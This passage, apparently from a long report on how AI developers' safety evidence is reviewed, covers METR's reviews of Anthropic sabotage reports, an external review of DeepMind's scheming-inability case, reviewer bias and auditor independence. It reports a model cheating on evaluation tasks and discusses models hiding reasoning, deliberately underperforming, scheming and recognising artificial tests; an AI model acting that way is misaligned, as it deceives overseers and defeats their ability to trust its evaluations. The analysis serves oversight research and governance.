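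METR's main remaining disagreement was about what the model could conceal. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that Anthropic hadn't specified how complex the tasks had to be, and that a model might act on bad motives without needing to write out any reasoning about them. METR thought this unlikely in practice, and found the report's evidence rigorous enough overall to support the conclusion that the risk was low.

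METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, is more critical. It mainly criticizes the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations used to look for goals the developer did not intend. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR marked its view of that claim as "uncertain".

METR questioned the assessment's sensitivity, meaning how likely it was to detect a real problem. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios. METR expected the model to recognise them as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often it did or how this changed the model's behaviour. The assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour. METR found that Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 attempts at METR's time-horizon tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though METR had not used identical equipment or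 checks for the two. None of this showed that the model had dangerous goals, but METR took it as a sign that the assessment might have missed other problems.

How much a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous depends on how many dangerous models the assessment detects. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result would lower that chance to 0.5% if the assessment detects 90% of such models, but only to 3.6% if it detects 30%. Nobody has published the actual detection rate for Anthropic's assessment.

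Anthropic's report considered eight ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. METR found the arguments against three of them weaker solely because those arguments relied on the same assessment.

METR also learned that some experiments had gone wrong. Anthropic privately told METR that one experiment, which tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and the model was probably worse at the task than the report stated. The error had exaggerated the danger, so correcting it was mildly reassuring, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report. Reviewers who find a harmless mistake should likewise ask why nobody caught it earlier.

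Other problems were easier to settle. An automatic scan of Anthropic's training environments for incentives to seek power failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had people check the missing ones, which largely resolved METR's concern. METR completed the review in three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March, with a shared chat channel for questions. Anthropic revised the report during that time, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues when it updated its review.

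| Subject of the review | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the report's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Agrees that the risk is very low | Rigorous enough overall |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible | Weak in several places; METR would be less confident without weeks of public use |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Agrees that the risk is very low | Inadequate; METR relies on outside evidence |

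With each review, METR relied more on evidence from outside the report. Three reviews on two subjects are too few to establish a trend, but this is what one would expect if claims that a model lacks a capability become harder to support as models improve.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion all three times, but this is weak evidence that the company's judgement is good enough without a screen. Three correct conclusions out of three are compatible with an error rate as high as 63%, by the formula used earlier for tests that never succeed. The models had also shown no sign of causing a catastrophe, so even a poor argument would probably have led to the right conclusion.

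### DeepMind's argument that its model can't scheme

METR had private documents and regular contact with Anthropic, but the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had very little private material or contact with the company. In the safety case, published in 2025, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*). DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

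DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form. Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm by scheming, S that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is operating. Then:

- If H, then both S and A.
- Either not S or not A.
- Therefore, not H.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the case depends on whether they are true and what the terms mean.

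DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere, it has described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide the exact threshold. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society does, the developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers. To continue, they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Without a definition, a reader can't tell what would count as evidence against the claim.

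The case also lacks a system model, a description of exactly what the developer claims is safe. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the language model with its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. The reviewers wrote their own description with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests examined only one, the language model. It was also unclear who would use the system, because "internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

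The weakest part of the argument is the support for the first premise. DeepMind claimed that a model would need exceptional stealth because people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph based on companies' past experience with employees. If someone is only 80% sure of the premise that a model needs both abilities, then even perfect evidence that it lacks one cannot guarantee more than 80% confidence in the conclusion through this argument alone.

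Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses they estimate at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is much stronger, because Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could limit its premise to deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence for the narrower premise.

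The reviewers used the reasoning behind likelihood ratios to assess DeepMind's test results, but gave their judgements in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because they considered numbers too subjective. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked exceptional stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. A threshold reviewer could admit these results as evidence for the narrower claim about the designed tasks and ask DeepMind to rewrite the broader claim about real use.

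It may be unfair to judge the document this strictly. The reviewers applied the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make such a decision or had only meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually open about its argument, and said the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply.

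### Keeping track of doubts

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised for writing and testing safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) has authors build arguments from five standard kinds of step. Because authors tend to look for support for their own conclusions, they must also search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and write counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion.

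*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) divides the method into three perspectives. In the positive one, the author builds the argument. In the negative one, the author looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them. In the residual one, somebody decides whether to accept the remaining doubts. According to Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper on confidence, a developer can respond to a defeater by showing that it is wrong, changing the system or the argument so that it no longer matters, or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. If a doubt is significant and the developer can neither remove nor reduce it, the safety case has failed to establish its main claim.

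The review of DeepMind's case lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance by the model could explain the low scores. But it did not estimate how large these risks were or explain why they were acceptable, so the doubts remained unresolved.

A developer could also make a weak case look thorough by counting defeaters. A measure called Baconian probability reports the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total. A developer that raised 40 trivial doubts, resolved them all and left two serious ones open would score 40 out of 42, although either of the two might invalidate the case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes a written record for each defeater of why it was raised, what it assumes and how badly it could damage the argument.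 The record is especially useful when somebody dismisses a defeater, because others can check the reasons.

### How soon the reviewers could have stopped

Before any detailed analysis, each of the six reviewers read DeepMind's case independently and wrote down their doubts. Their combined lists already included many of the problems they later described at length, and it was clear to them that the case was incomplete. The reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more.

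Barrett and colleagues write that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case quickly, on grounds they had discovered "very early on", and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. Instead, they spent part of their four months writing what the developer would normally supply, including a definition of severe harm, a description of the system and an analysis of how harm could come about.

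This is the most direct support for a threshold review in any of the four cases. It comes from the reviewers' judgement afterwards, not from an experiment, and they had studied the standards for safety cases just before they read this one. An early rejection would also have kept the team from learning how weak the key premise was, which it discovered by searching for counterexamples and checking the cited literature. Early rejection therefore works best when the developer is likely to come back with a better version. When a team gets only one chance to comment on a published document, it may do more good by finishing the review.

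### A threshold review in seven steps

A reviewer could turn the lessons of these cases into a procedure that starts with the quickest checks:

| Step | What the reviewer does | What happens if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Identifies the claim and the decision it is meant to support | Return the file and ask for both |
| 2. Definitions | Checks that the file defines its key terms, the system, its users and how long the claim will hold | Return the file with a list of what is missing |
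| 3. Essential support | Marks every premise and result that the conclusion can't do without | The developer supports the premise or narrows the claim |
| 4. Ability to detect danger | Asks whether each essential result would have looked different if the claim were false | Exclude the result for that claim until the developer repairs and repeats the test |
| 5. Records | Compares the summary with the raw answers, logs or scores | Correct the summary, and check more records if the error is serious |
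| 6. Defeaters | Records each remaining doubt, its severity and who has accepted it | Flag the doubt; if it is serious and nobody can justify accepting it, the claim fails |
| 7. Verdict | States whether the file alone can support the claim, and lists outside evidence separately | Pass the file on with its flags, or tell the decision-maker not to rely on the claim |

The reviewer would return DeepMind's safety case at the first or second step. Anthropic's section on automated research would get further because it names the model and states a clear conclusion. At step 3 the reviewer would flag the survey and the unsupported assumption that AI research comes first. At step 4 the reviewer would reject the survey as evidence of a "very low" chance, because it gave employees no way to distinguish a 30% chance from a 1% chance. At step 5 the reviewer would notice the missing answer, and at step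 6 would record the possibility that AI speeds up research without fully automating it. The reviewer would conclude that the file did not support the claim, then list whatever other evidence existed at the time.

The first two steps require only the document, so a reviewer could probably complete them in a day or two. A reviewer who stops there should tell the developer by letter that nobody has examined the rest, as the NRC does in its letters, and should pass on any other doubts from the first reading. For steps 3 and 4, reviewers should work alone before they compare notes or read the developer's own list of weaknesses. The DeepMind team found that this produced a wider range of objections.

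Executives who have METR's test results should use them, even though step 7 keeps outside evidence separate. If they approve a model because of those results, they should record that reason. Otherwise, the 16-person survey may become a precedent for the next model.

The procedure is for claims that a model is safe. A warning that fails step 4 or 5 should still go to the decision-maker with a flag, and a developer should be able to send a returned file forward despite objections.

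Step 5 is the hardest for an outsider because the developer's own staff can most easily get the relevant records. METR saw summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees but not the messages themselves, and the DeepMind team had no internal records.

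## When the reviewer works for the developer

An employee of Anthropic could have asked to read the messages that METR saw only in summary, and could have asked before the risk report came out. Staff reviewers can open the raw logs and sit in while colleagues design a test. They also know things that nobody writes down, such as which tool keeps crashing. But they draw a salary from the company whose release they may be holding up, and many own shares in it. (An embedded evaluator, an outsider with access close to an employee's, is an attempt to get the access without the salary.)

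### How much bias access can make up for

Suppose that 30% of safety files contain a serious flaw, and that a reviewer passes every sound file and a share m of the flawed ones. The chance that a file is flawed although it has passed is then:

0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7)

| Reviewer | Share of flawed files that pass | Chance that a passed file is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased employee with full access | 20% | 7.9% |
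| Honest outsider who sees only the documents | 50% | 17.6% |
| Biased employee with full access | 60% | 20.5% |
| Nobody | 100% | 30% |

The numbers are invented. Both employees find 80% of the flaws, but the biased one decides that half of those don't matter. As a result, 20% of the flawed files pass because the biased employee misses the flaw, and another 40% pass because he or she is lenient. The outsider is completely honest but does only slightly better, because half of the flaws can't be seen from the documents.

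An employee with this much access remains the better choice as long as they excuse fewer than 37.5% of the flaws they find, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. Replacing staff reviewers with independent people who see less can therefore let more flaws through. Having the outsider read the files after the biased employee would help more. If the outsider caught half of the remaining flawed files, the chance of a flaw in a passed file would fall to 11.4%. The gain would be smaller if the employee tended to excuse flaws that don't show in the documents.

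The board can't tell from the word "passed" which kind of reviewer it has. If directors assume a biased employee is unbiased, they will underestimate the chance of a flaw by more than half.

Access also helps only if someone thinks to look. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic's staff had access to this information, yet the company's February risk report did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic raised its estimate of the February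 risk from "very low" to "low". An outside tip revealed a second problem on the same platforms, where contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work.

### The side that pays

Psychologists have measured how far an employer can sway an expert. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders and deceived them about who had hired them.

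Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers recruited 118 practitioners from 15 states by offering free training on two instruments. The PCL-R is a checklist of psychopathic traits that a clinician scores, and the Static-99 is a more standardised tool for estimating the risk that a sexual offender will reoffend. Three weeks later, all but ten came back to score files for $100 each. A retired lawyer told half of them that he was with the prosecution and the other half that he was with the defence, gave a 15-minute pep talk for that side, and left. Everyone scored the same three files from real cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the job was an experiment.

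On all three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, like the opposing experts a court might hear. The prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs, when ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Static-99 scores differed in the same direction, but less.

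The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a short talk and a few hundred dollars. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the employer made no difference.

*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, notes that not every expert showed the bias. But the experts were poor judges of who was at risk. When the researchers later sent them their scores, public-sector experts thought private practitioners would be the vulnerable ones, and older and younger experts blamed each other. A company therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether they feel independent.

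More recent work is less clear-cut. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave a summary of a child abuse case to 159 people with some training in the field, more than half of them students. They told each participant to imagine working for the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim, or the court. The choice of client did not significantly affect how credible participants found the child's statement, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined it. A reviewer in an AI company could likewise reach a fair verdict and still write a memo that emphasises the reassuring results.

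Half of the participants also used a structured method from intelligence analysis. They listed the possible explanations, compared each one with each piece of evidence in a grid, and dropped any evidence that fitted all the explanations equally well. A threshold reviewer similarly discards a test that a dangerous model and a harmless one would both fail. The method had no significant effect on the ratings or on the choice of evidence. The study was smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but two earlier studies of similar remedies had also found little benefit.

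Some bias may exist before a reviewer is hired. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death penalty cases. Most would work for anyone, but 18 would work for the defence and not the prosecution, and these were the strongest opponents of the death penalty. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Similarly, people who think a developer is reckless may never apply for a job there, which would leave the company with reviewers who find its plans reasonable. Selection could also make reviewers more critical, because worry about AI is a common reason for joining a safety team.

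None of these people were reviewing AI tests. An employee has a much longer and closer tie to a company than the experts had to a lawyer they met once, but nobody asks the employee to help one side win a trial. The kind of flaw probably matters more than these differences. A search tool that crashed on every question leaves a reviewer little room for interpretation. Whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out an ability is a matter of judgement, like scoring the PCL-R, so an employer's wishes can have more influence on the reviewer's answer.

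### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American aviation has relied on employee reviewers for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to approve designs. They work in a unit inside the company and answer to its managers, although they are supposed to represent the FAA when they review designs.

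Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a new flight control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The U.S. House transportation committee investigated and published its final report in September 2020.

The committee describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

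An outsider with only Boeing's submissions could not have known about the simulator session, and the insiders who did know didn't pass the information on. This is an example of the biased employee in the table, although the committee's evidence doesn't show whether each of them feared for their job, thought the result unimportant or assumed somebody else would report it.

The inquiries disagreed about whether delegation was to blame. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and warned against radical changes. The House committee itself described other disputes in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, so having the government employ the reviewer does not guarantee independent review either.

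Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which made retaliation harder, but that the panel still saw opportunities for it, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first.

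### What banks call effective challenge

Banks check their own work differently. They use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and a bad model can lose them a great deal of money. For 15 years the main American guidance on these models was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which called for models to be validated by people other than their developers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, replaced that letter on 17 April 2026.

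The new text keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence within the bank to "effect any change". Boeing's representatives had the expertise, but the survey casts doubt on their independence and influence.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people involved and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer could adopt almost the same rule for when staff want to use a model before its review is complete. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to assess risk across models that share assumptions, data or methods, since one flaw could affect them all. Five tests that use the same scaffold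 are less reassuring than they seem for the same reason.

In other respects the revision is looser than its predecessor. SR 11-7 had said that validators should generally have no stake in whether a model is found valid. Under the new guidance, a validation's quality depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk management, though banks should still watch for conflicts between developers' and validators' incentives. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices that result. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so a bank that uses Claude or ChatGPT can't simply apply it to them.

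Rigorous people can be partial without noticing. The experts in Murrie and colleagues' study were well trained and used established instruments, but they still tended to favour the side they believed was employing them. This is an argument for keeping the older wording, even though rigour matters more than where reviewers sit in the organisation, and a separate department that approves everything is useless.

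### Who can stop a file at an AI company

The three conditions are useful for examining in-house reviewers at AI developers, who rarely lack expertise. Their independence and standing depend on who appoints them, whether they can send a file back, who can overrule them, and whether the board hears about their objections.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group can demand better evidence by ordering a deep dive, but it can't block a release, because the chief executive or a person he designates can reject its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But under the framework, the group's disagreements don't automatically go to the committee, so a director would have to know there was something to ask about.

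Anthropic describes a step that resembles a threshold review. Before the company's leaders approve a risk report, it asks its own staff for feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The company commits to collecting this feedback but says only that it "may" use it to improve the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model.

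The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the internal feedback, including any objections, but usually after the decision. The exception is when marginal risk plays a major part in the argument. They must then approve the report themselves, so they see the feedback in time to refuse.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually wide job. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives reports of violations. One person with all this information can act quickly, but a reviewer who thinks the officer has accepted weak evidence would be complaining about the person who decides what the policy means. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting staff report violations to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by also sending complaints about the officer's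 conduct to a board member.

Anthropic's best-known in-house reviewers are its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covers sabotage, says the company showed the team everything it had redacted from the public version. Anthropic also published the team's review next to METR's. The staff who wrote the report did not accept every criticism, and Anthropic published it with the disagreements unresolved instead of waiting for a consensus. That is a good precedent for open dissent, but it was an easy case because no decision under the company's policy depended on the report. For a later report, Anthropic again gave the team the redacted text and asked for its opinion on the redactions.

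Review by the developer's own staff does not reliably ensure that the evidence is sound. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the documents METR received included a draft internal review of the February report, which contained the 16-person survey.

For its August 2026 report, Anthropic also tried using its own Mythos 5 model as a reviewer. It gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that this took 24 minutes, compared with the weeks METR needed. The model's review described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for entirely redacting an important incident. It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether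 to raise the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said that with more time two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, and published the report anyway. Outsiders learned something they could not have found out themselves. But the reviewer could not send the report back. It was also a Claude model assessing a report about Claude models, a fact stated in the opening lines of its review. A model with hidden goals would be a poor judge of whether the company had looked hard enough for them.

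Google DeepMind has published the least about its arrangements. The governance body that judges its safety cases can presumably reject one, but the company doesn't appear to have published who chooses the members for a given case, whether an executive can overrule them, or what happens to a minority view.

| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's internal reviewers | Google DeepMind's governance body |
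|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The company's leadership | The policy doesn't specify | Apparently not public |
| Can they return a file? | They can order a deep dive | They can criticise it, but have no stated power to return it | Probably, by finding the safety case inadequate |
| Who can overrule them? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently not public |
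| Does dissent reach the board? | Only if the board asks | Yes, but usually after the decision | Apparently not public |

These are the written rules, and the reviewers' influence in practice also depends on the chief executive. If the chief executive always deferred to them, the powers they lack would not matter, but private pressure could make even the powers they have worthless.

In-house reviewers matter most for models that a company uses only internally, since no customer or journalist can try them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that governance of such internal use appeared to be absent. They proposed that each company set up a team to monitor how staff use its most advanced systems and a separate board to oversee decisions about that use. Anthropic's risk reports have since begun to cover some internal models. The August report disclosed Model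 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests.

### A power that nobody had used

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could make up for some of these weaknesses. Since 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy has let the Trust request an outside review of all or part of a risk report and approve the choice of outside reviewers. It also requires the company to brief the Trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026).

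The Trust had not used this power when the August report appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was broadly positive about the report but thought the Trust should use the power next time at the latest. The August report would have been a good candidate because it corrected an earlier risk estimate, covered an unreleased model and followed an argument among senior staff. The trustees may have been satisfied with their briefings, but those come from the company, so they are exposed to the same bias as the report.

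A request might also come too late to affect a decision. Under the policy, outside reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally decided. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would make the power much more useful.

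### Checking the reviewers

Large companies in other industries have a team that checks whether their controls work. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in his 2023 paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that these developers need one too. He builds on a standard division of labour with three lines. The people who build and run the product manage its risks day to day, risk specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors assess whether the whole arrangement works. The auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

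According to Schuett, internal auditors could discover that a safety practice doesn't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer employees somewhere to take their concerns. Informing the board is the most relevant of these to a threshold review, because directors otherwise hear about the evidence from the executives who want a decision.

An internal auditor would check the reviewer's work without repeating it on each file. The Federal Reserve takes the same approach for banks, where auditors generally leave validation to the validators and assess whether it is rigorous. At an AI developer, the auditor could follow the suggestion to plant known flaws in old files and count how many the reviewers catch. The auditor could also compare the flaws that reviewers wrote down with those that reached the board. That comparison would have exposed the problem at Boeing, where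 reviewers knew more than they reported.

Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks. Audits slow things down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefit depends on whether the auditors can spot problems. Few people understand both auditing and AI evaluations. Auditors also work for the company, so they still have a conflict of interest, but it is milder because an auditor whose pay the board sets has less to lose by annoying the executive in charge of a launch.

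Anthropic already has something similar. It regularly reviews how it implements its policy, and about once a year it hires an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. But the firm reviews only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could confirm that Anthropic had collected internal feedback on a survey without asking whether the survey could support the conclusion drawn from it.

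### Five changes and what they would cost

A company that employs its own reviewers can still reduce their bias and make it easier to see. The easiest change is to have the reviewer write down, before anyone knows the results, what a test must show, how many failed runs are too many and which answers need a follow-up. Had Anthropic's staff done this, they would have broken their own rule by questioning only the employees with worrying answers. Murrie and colleagues also found less bias on the more standardised of their two instruments.

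A reviewer should be free to add criteria to the list later, with a date and a reason for each, because AI tests change every few months and a list written in March won't cover a fault that first appears in June. Otzipka and Volbert's results suggest that structure may not change how people think, but an auditor can still compare the reviewer's judgement with the list.

A separate reporting line would address standing as well as independence. A board committee, rather than the executive responsible for the launch, would set the reviewers' pay and approve any dismissal. The reviewers could still sit among the testers, since only decisions about their careers need to move. Keeping them there responds to the usual complaint, which is that engineers would see the reviewers as inspectors and might stop mentioning over lunch that a tool was crashing. The company would then lose the informal access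 that makes an employee useful as a reviewer. A separate reporting line won't remove the reviewers' interest in the value of their shares, and the 2024 findings on Boeing suggest that managers retain some influence over pay regardless of the formal structure.

An employee who wants a launch to go ahead could also use the screen to remove a warning, and a board that sees only the evidence that passed would never find out. The company should send the board a list of all the evidence the reviewers rejected and why, and of every time an executive overruled a reviewer. The list should omit scores from worthless tests, because directors might anchor on them.

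Company lawyers will object to that list because it would be the first thing an opposing lawyer asked for after an accident. They have a point, and some reviewers would respond by writing as vaguely as possible. But a company that rejected evidence for good reasons would have those reasons on file. Directors might also complain about the length, but limiting each item to one or two sentences would fix that.

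Reviewers who disagree about evidence need protection that few policies provide. Anthropic lets employees report violations of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives the board quarterly updates on the reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But a reviewer who thinks a test is too weak usually has no violation to report, because the company may have followed every step and still relied on a bad survey. Protection should therefore cover written disagreements about evidence, and the board should receive them in the reviewer's own words before the decision.

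Anonymity offers little protection in a team of six, where everyone knows who objected. Strong protection could also make it hard to remove a reviewer who is bad at the job or who opposes every release on principle. No rule clearly separates such reviewers from conscientious critics, but a record of past objections would help, because an auditor could check how many identified real flaws.

The last change is to let outsiders recheck a random sample of files with the same access the employee had. If each file has a one-in-five chance of selection and a reviewer has excused serious flaws in three files, the chance that the outsiders examine at least one of the three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The main benefit would come from reviewers knowing about the rechecks in advance. If that led the biased employee in the earlier example to excuse a quarter of the flaws instead of half, the chance of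 a flaw in a passed file would fall from 20.5% to 14.6%, which is lower than the honest outsider achieved with documents alone.

Developers reasonably worry about giving outsiders raw logs that contain trade secrets or instructions for making weapons. Checking a sample in the company's offices limits the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. With only a few major models a year, a one-in-five sample might miss every important file, so the company should always include any model close to a capability threshold. Somebody other than the developer should draw the rest of the sample, or the reviewers will soon learn which files won't be checked.

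## When outside reviewers depend on the developer

An outsider who rechecks a developer's files doesn't draw a salary from the company, but usually needs its permission to see the model, talk to staff and publish the results. People often ask whether such a reviewer is independent, as if the answer were yes or no. It is easier to judge independence as seven separate questions:

- Who selects the reviewer?
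- Who pays?
- What may the reviewer see?
- When does the review take place, and for how long?
- Who edits the report?
- Who can block publication?
- Must the decision wait for the reviewer?

A reviewer can depend on the developer in some ways but not in others. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies but has needed their permission to publish some of its work. An auditor paid by a company could in principle have full access and a guaranteed right to publish.

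### Choosing and paying the reviewer

OpenAI offers all its outside testers compensation, as money or free use of its models, though some decline it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says that payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please it. But a tester who hopes to work on the next model still has a reason not to annoy OpenAI.

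An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on them in other ways. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports METR's disclosure that working with unreleased models and getting some computing for free gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one METR project had close personal relationships with such staff.

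Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Another part of its business partners with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. NPR found no mention of the conflict in either company's press release.

Strict rules against such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. A narrower rule is more practical. Apollo Research, for instance, removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluations of that company.

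Economists have tested what happens when the company under review no longer chooses and pays the reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the experiment made three changes:

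- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
- A second team went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, which the researchers call back-checks.

In the second year, auditors in the new system could also earn more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements suggested that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a factory with median emissions to about the 42nd percentile if emissions follow a bell curve. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

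This is better evidence than anything available on AI evaluators, because the researchers assigned factories to the two systems at random and measured what the auditors should have reported. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The factories cleaned up because honest reports went to a regulator that could punish them, whereas an AI evaluator's report often goes to no one with that power.

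A similar scheme for AI would need a fund that developers pay into and a body that assigns reviewers. Assignment would be less random than in Gujarat, since only two or three organisations may be able to judge a virology test. Back-checks would be easier to copy. A second team could re-mark a random sample of transcripts and compare its marks with the first team's. It would have more trouble checking whether the testers tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities, because no instrument measures how much effort is enough.

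### Four working days

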